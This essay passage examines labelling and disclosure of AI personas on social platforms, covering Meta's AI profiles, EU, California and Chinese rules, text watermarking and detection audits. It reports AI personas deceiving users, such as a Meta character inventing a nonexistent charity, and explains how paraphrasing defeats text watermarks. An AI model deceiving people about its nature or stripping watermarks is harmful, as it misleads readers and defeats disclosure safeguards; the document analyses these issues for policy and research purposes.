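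A platform could require each controller to hold a personhood credential and group their agents by the tag the credential produces. It could then cap the number of agents per person and show readers how many controllers are behind a thread, while the controllers stay anonymous even to the platform. But nobody could trace a controller who did serious harm, and the platform could do no more than ban them. A company that runs many personas would need a different arrangement, since it isn't a person and may have good reason to exceed the cap. It could register under its own name, as businesses already do to obtain some website certificates.

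## Labels and disclosure rules

A company already knows which accounts on its service are personas it made, and it can tell users by labelling those accounts.

A platform knows much less about accounts that outsiders bring, such as Instagram's synthetic influencers, than about accounts it runs itself, and a label on outsiders' accounts depends on what the controller declares. When a person steers an agent, the label "AI" correctly describes how the text was written but may mislead readers about whose idea it was. When people post LLM-written text from their own accounts, labelling the account as AI would be wrong because it belongs to a person.

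### Badges, flags and notices

Some platforms leave labelling to the account's owner. On Mastodon, an owner can tick a box declaring an account automated, and the profile then shows a badge. Twitter introduced a similar label in 2022, which also linked to the account of the person running the bot. Discord, a chat service, automatically puts a tag next to the name of every account made with its developer tools, and the owner can't remove it. An ordinary account that someone automates against the rules gets no tag.

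*Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of how feeds credit AI-generated content, borrows a distinction from signalling theory that fits these cases. A "handicap" signal takes so many resources to fake that lying isn't worthwhile. A self-declared label is a "conventional" signal, which is reliable only if other people punish liars. Instagram's plan to limit the reach of unlabelled AI profiles is an attempt to provide that punishment.

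Character.AI has used a notice in the chat window telling users that the character is not a real person and that they should treat its words as fiction. That works for people who open a chat, but in a shared feed, people mostly see a persona's posts and comments, and may never open its profile or start a chat. Only a label beside the persona's name, wherever the name appears, reaches all of them.

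### Meta's labelled characters

Meta labeled its AI profiles, though much of the argument about them overlooked this. According to Ammon News' *Meta is killing off its own AI-powered Instagram and Facebook profiles*, Meta introduced the profiles in September 2023 and had shut most of them by summer 2024. One character, Liv, was described in her biography as a "proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller", and another, Carter, offered dating advice. Both profiles were labeled as managed by Meta. In pictures reproduced by PetaPixel, Liv and another character, Brian, are also each described as an AI managed by Meta.

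When readers rediscovered the accounts in January 2025, they objected to things that the label didn't address, including the invented identities. According to GZERO Media's *Meta wants AI users but maybe not like this*, Liv's replies in one conversation stated that none of its creators was Black. Brian, presented as a grandfather, falsely told a CNN reporter that Meta had based him on interviews with retirees at a New York charity that doesn't exist. A reader who had seen the label would know that Brian was an AI but could still believe the charity existed.

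Users also couldn't block the accounts. Meta called this a bug and gave it as the reason for deleting them, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta quickly deletes AI accounts and posts after intense backlash*. A spokesperson described the profiles as an early experiment and said the executive's remarks to the Financial Times were about a long-term vision.

The anger over these profiles doesn't show that labels don't help. Few people had looked at the profiles while they were active, so the anger came largely from people who first heard of them in news stories that described them as part of a plan to fill Facebook with AI users. Nobody knows how people would have reacted to the same profiles without labels, but they probably wouldn't have been more pleased.

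### Europe's Article 50

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026. It distinguishes *providers*, who develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, from *deployers*, who use one for more than private purposes. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, divides the article into four duties, two for each group. One of them concerns emotion recognition and biometric systems. The others bear on personas:

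- Providers of systems that interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can read, and make it detectable.
- Deployers must disclose *deep fakes*, which are realistic AI-made images, audio or video resembling real people, places or events. They must also disclose AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

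The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and gave systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. That date has passed, so all these duties now apply to both old and new systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI bots on social networks among the systems that must disclose that they are AI. The guidelines aren't binding, but national authorities will rely on them. They define interaction as a two-way exchange, so someone who comments on a persona's post and gets an answer must be told it is AI, while someone who only reads the post need not be. For readers, the AI Act requires a hidden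 mark in the post, plus a visible label if the post contains a deep fake or unreviewed text on a matter of public interest. A caption about the persona's weekend, for example, needs no visible label for people who only read it.

For people who do reply, a clause in the terms of service isn't enough. Neither is a general statement that a website uses AI, because it doesn't tell users which replies come from an AI. The Commission thinks one prominent notice before a person's first exchange is usually enough, but it wants reminders where people may become attached, as with AI companions. It also expects a system to disclose what it is whenever somebody asks about its nature or origin, so a company can't instruct a persona to stay in character by insisting that it is human. Agents must also disclose on whose behalf they act, which comes close to naming the controller.

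These rules are hard to apply to Moltbook. People can read but not reply, so there is arguably no interaction to disclose. The Commission exempts messages between AI systems from marking only if no human sees them, and on Moltbook humans see everything. The agents' text should presumably carry the hidden mark, even though every visitor knows that the site is meant for AI.

The Act requires little of a platform that only hosts other people's AI content. The Commission encourages such platforms to preserve labels and help users recognise AI material, without making them liable. It also exempts deployers acting in a purely personal capacity, and gives the example of an individual who spreads deep fakes on social media. A hobbyist running a covert persona could therefore avoid the duty to label, but the maker of the software could not. The people behind Instagram's synthetic influencers earn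 money from them, so they count as professionals. Their fake photographs with celebrities seem clearly to be deep fakes, but it is harder to say whether a portrait of a woman who doesn't exist is one.

### California and China

California's older law took effect in July 2019. Section 17941 of the Business and Professions Code forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or a vote, and disclosure is a complete defence. The law defines a bot as an online account for which "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts do not result from a person. It exempts platforms and gives individuals no right to sue, according to Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*.

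This law doesn't require a label on a persona that posts pictures of vintage cars. It would also allow forty labelled personas to praise one restaurant, even if the restaurant had commissioned them all, because it covers only deception that starts from a false identity. An owner who dictates a large share of an agent's posts might argue that the agent isn't a bot.

In 2025, Assembly Member Lori Wilson proposed widening the law with *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025). In a statement included in a California State Assembly analysis, she argued that people have a right to know who or what they are dealing with online, including on social media, and that the bill bans nothing. A committee held the bill that August.

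California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* requires the operator to issue a clear notice if a reasonable person would take such a chatbot for a human. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) describes protecting users, especially minors, from being misled as a main aim. The legislature clearly had private chats in mind. A persona that only posts and never replies to anyone is probably outside the definition, but one that remembers regular commenters and asks about their children might be inside it.

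A second law, signed in September 2026, will tighten the rules for children. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), operators will have to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Most of the duties start on 1 July 2027. The chatbot's long-term memory must be off by default for children, so a persona would not remember its young followers from one conversation to the next.

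California may adopt a separate disclosure rule for advertising. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe a bill that would require disclosure when an advertisement prominently features a "synthetic performer", a realistic depiction of a person who doesn't exist. The bill was awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September. New York passed a similar law in 2025.

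China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require makers of AI tools to add visible labels in specified cases and hidden ones in file metadata. Users who post AI content must declare it. Platforms must check each file's metadata and label the post as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such. The label reads "possibly" AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and "suspected" if only the platform's own checks find traces of AI. A user may ask a tool maker for output without the visible label, but the maker must then keep a record for at least six months.

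The table applies the three regimes to accounts in a shared feed. Courts and regulators could read some of them differently.

| Situation | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's persona answers a comment | Company must inform the commenter | Notice, if the persona can sustain a relationship and could pass for human | Visible label |
| Someone reads a persona's post and scrolls on | Hidden mark; visible label only for deep fakes and some public-interest text | Nothing, unless the persona hides being AI to win a sale or vote | Visible label |
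| A private person posts LLM-written text | Nothing for that person to do | Nothing | Person must declare it |
| An outsider runs a covert persona for profit | Duties fall on the controller and the tool's maker | Unlawful if meant to deceive people into a purchase or vote | Controller must declare it, and the platform must check for traces |

### Watermarks in text

The EU requirement to mark AI output is harder to meet for text than for pictures. A picture file can carry metadata, but text loses its metadata when someone copies and pastes it. That leaves watermarking, in which the developer hides a signal in the model's choice of words.

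In a well-known design, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a program acts just before the model picks each token. It feeds the previous token and a secret key into a function whose output looks random, and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. Then it makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. Because the split changes from token to token, readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can recreate every split and count the green tokens. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the test score is

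z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

In text written without the watermark, about half the tokens are green, so the score is usually near 0. If the watermark raises the share to 75%, the expected score is half the square root of the number of tokens, which is about 7 for 200 tokens and less than 2 for 15.

The next table shows the share of watermarked posts a detector would catch if it wrongly flagged at most about one human post in 32,000. The last column is for posts that someone has reworded enough to lower the green share to 60%.

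| Length of post | Caught, as the model wrote it | Caught after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 1.3% | 0.05% |
| 50 tokens | 26% | 0.2% |
| 200 tokens | over 99.9% | 11% |

Rewording works because each token's colour depends on the one before it. Replacing a word randomly recolours both that word and the next, so replacing a bit more than a third of the words, scattered through the text, is enough to reach 60%. A controller can automate this with a second model that has no watermark. Predictable text also carries a weak mark, because when the next word is nearly certain, the watermark has almost no effect on which word the model picks.

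A detector can add up the counts from many posts by one account. Watermarks have an advantage over ordinary text detectors here, because even in a non-native speaker's careful English, only half the words should be green. The detector has to count each repeated phrase only once, since the same words always get the same colours.

Reading the mark requires a key, and it is hard to decide who should hold it. If only the developer has it, users depend on the developer's tool, but if everyone has it, a controller can remove the mark precisely or forge it to make a person's post look AI-generated. The Commission requires providers to make detection available to people who encounter the content, and would ideally like standard tools that run on those people's own devices. Even without the key, a controller with unlimited access to a detection tool could keep rewording a post until the tool no longer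 detected the mark.

Output has no watermark when controllers run the model themselves with marking switched off. The Commission also exempts very short output, such as single words and image captions. If a company already has a list of its personas, watermarks add little beyond helping it recognise their posts after someone copies them elsewhere.

### What labels do to readers

Experiments on labels have mostly tested single posts, images or profiles rather than personas that people follow for months. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports one of the better experiments, a survey of a nationally representative sample of British adults. Labelling text as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate but had little effect on the three other outcomes it measured. Drawing more attention to the use of AI weakened the effect on accuracy ratings.

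*Unspectacular Feed* summarises research in which labels reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that disclosed only that a post was AI-generated barely affected whether people intended to engage with it. Labels about the harm a post might do discouraged sharing more effectively.

The evidence on persuasion is the least encouraging for labels. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on a chatbot that flattered its users. A plain notice that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on how people saw it. A label disclosing its tendency to flatter lowered moral trust in it slightly, by 0.18 standard deviations, but left people about as likely to take its advice. The plain notice may have had no effect because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. Users of a mixed platform often wouldn't know, so the result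 may not apply there.

Concealed AI use doesn't seem to put readers off by itself. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found no general loss of trust among people who weren't told that an LLM had altered the posts they read. Posts could seem more credible when the prompt let the model add new material, even though nobody had checked the additions. Controllers therefore risk more by disclosing AI use than by leaving it unlabelled.

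### Whether unlabelled accounts seem more human

Labels also change how people see unlabeled content. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research on warnings attached to disputed posts. When only some posts have a warning, people find the rest more credible, even after the researchers explain how they chose which posts to label. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which labels on AI images made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images.

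Nobody seems to have tested this on whole accounts, but arithmetic suggests that it would happen and that readers would be right to reason this way. In the earlier example, a service has 60,000 company personas and 40,000 accounts that claim to be people, of which 2,000 are covertly AI. Without labels, a random account has a 38% chance of being a person. Once the company labels its own personas, an unlabelled account has a 95% chance. The labels give readers better information about 98,000 accounts, but they also make the 2,000 covert AI accounts far more believable.

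Mixing people and AIs can also lower trust. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and told some participants that an AI had written them. Trust in the supposed AI profiles fell only among people who thought they were looking at a mixture. The researchers called this the replicant effect, and a platform that mixes people and AIs reproduces its conditions. Because humans wrote every profile, the experiment measures suspicion and does not show how an AI profile falsely labeled as human would fare.

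### Personas without labels

The best argument against labelling every persona is that some readers follow one as a character in a serial and don't want a reminder on each instalment. The Commission also worries about "banner blindness" if notices appear too often. Its exception for cases where the AI is obvious covers characters in a single-player game, because the player knows that no other person can be in the game. SB 243 also exempts some video game bots.

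That reasoning doesn't apply to a shared feed, where readers can't tell which accounts belong to other people. The Commission limits the exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt" that the interaction is artificial, and no mixed platform with convincing personas meets that standard. An agent-only service comes much closer to meeting it, as long as it actually keeps people out.

Consent at sign-up is similarly limited because it doesn't tell users which accounts are AI, and it doesn't cover visitors without an account or people who see a screenshot. A company could reasonably show AI labels by default and let each user hide them. Users would then see the labels before deciding whether to hide them, and those who wanted the fiction could have it without imposing it on others.

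The case against labelling people who use an LLM to write is stronger. The British results suggest that readers would trust their posts less even when the posts are accurate, and much of this distrust would fall on people writing in a second language. A label stating whether a person or a program runs the account avoids this. Readers still wouldn't know who wrote each sentence, but on most social networks they have never known how much help a writer had.

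### Detection as an audit

Labels cover AI accounts that the platform made or whose operators are honest. Detection can estimate how many unlabeled AI accounts remain, even if it misclassifies some accounts.

Suppose the company wants to know how many of its 40,000 unlabelled accounts are covertly AI. It runs the detector from the earlier examples, which flags 3,700 and passes 36,300. Staff then investigate 200 random accounts from each group, using login records, a conversation, or a check like Reddit's. They would find about 97 AI accounts in the flagged sample and perhaps one in the other. Applying those rates to the full groups gives an estimate of about 2,000 covert AI accounts, with a margin of error of roughly 450. If staff instead investigated 400 accounts chosen at random from all 40,000, the margin would be about 850.

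A detector that is wrong about half the accounts it flags is good enough for this purpose, because nobody loses an account over a flag. Using the same sort of evidence for China's "suspected" label is riskier, because people flagged by mistake are publicly labeled.

The audit's estimate is a lower limit, because the audit counts a persona as a person if its controller runs it well enough to convince the staff investigating it. Comparing two sources of evidence improves the estimate a little. Suppose the detector leads to 900 confirmed covert accounts, users' reports lead to 400, and 180 are on both lists. The detector found 180 of the 400 accounts that users found, or 45%. If it finds 45% of all covert accounts, there are 2,000 of them. This method assumes that the two sources miss accounts independently, but careless personas probably show up on both lists more often than careful ones, which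 would make this estimate too low as well.

Auditing gets harder as more personas are labelled. If half of the 2,000 covert controllers identified themselves, about a third of the detector's remaining flags would be correct, down from about half. Outside auditors also need the platform to include its labels in the data it shares, so they can exclude the known personas.

An auditor can also test the system by creating unlabelled AI accounts and recording how many the platform catches. This measures the catch rate on accounts known to be AI, although an auditor's personas may be easier or harder to spot than a fraudster's. The AI Act exempts systems that serve only scientific research from Article 50, and the Commission gives the example of testing whether people can tell an AI from a human. It is unclear whether an audit would count as research. The AI accounts on r/changemyview were also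 run for research, but people who had replied to them in good faith did not consider that much of a justification. An auditor could avoid repeating this by limiting test accounts to places set aside for them or keeping them out of conversations with users, though either would make the test less realistic.
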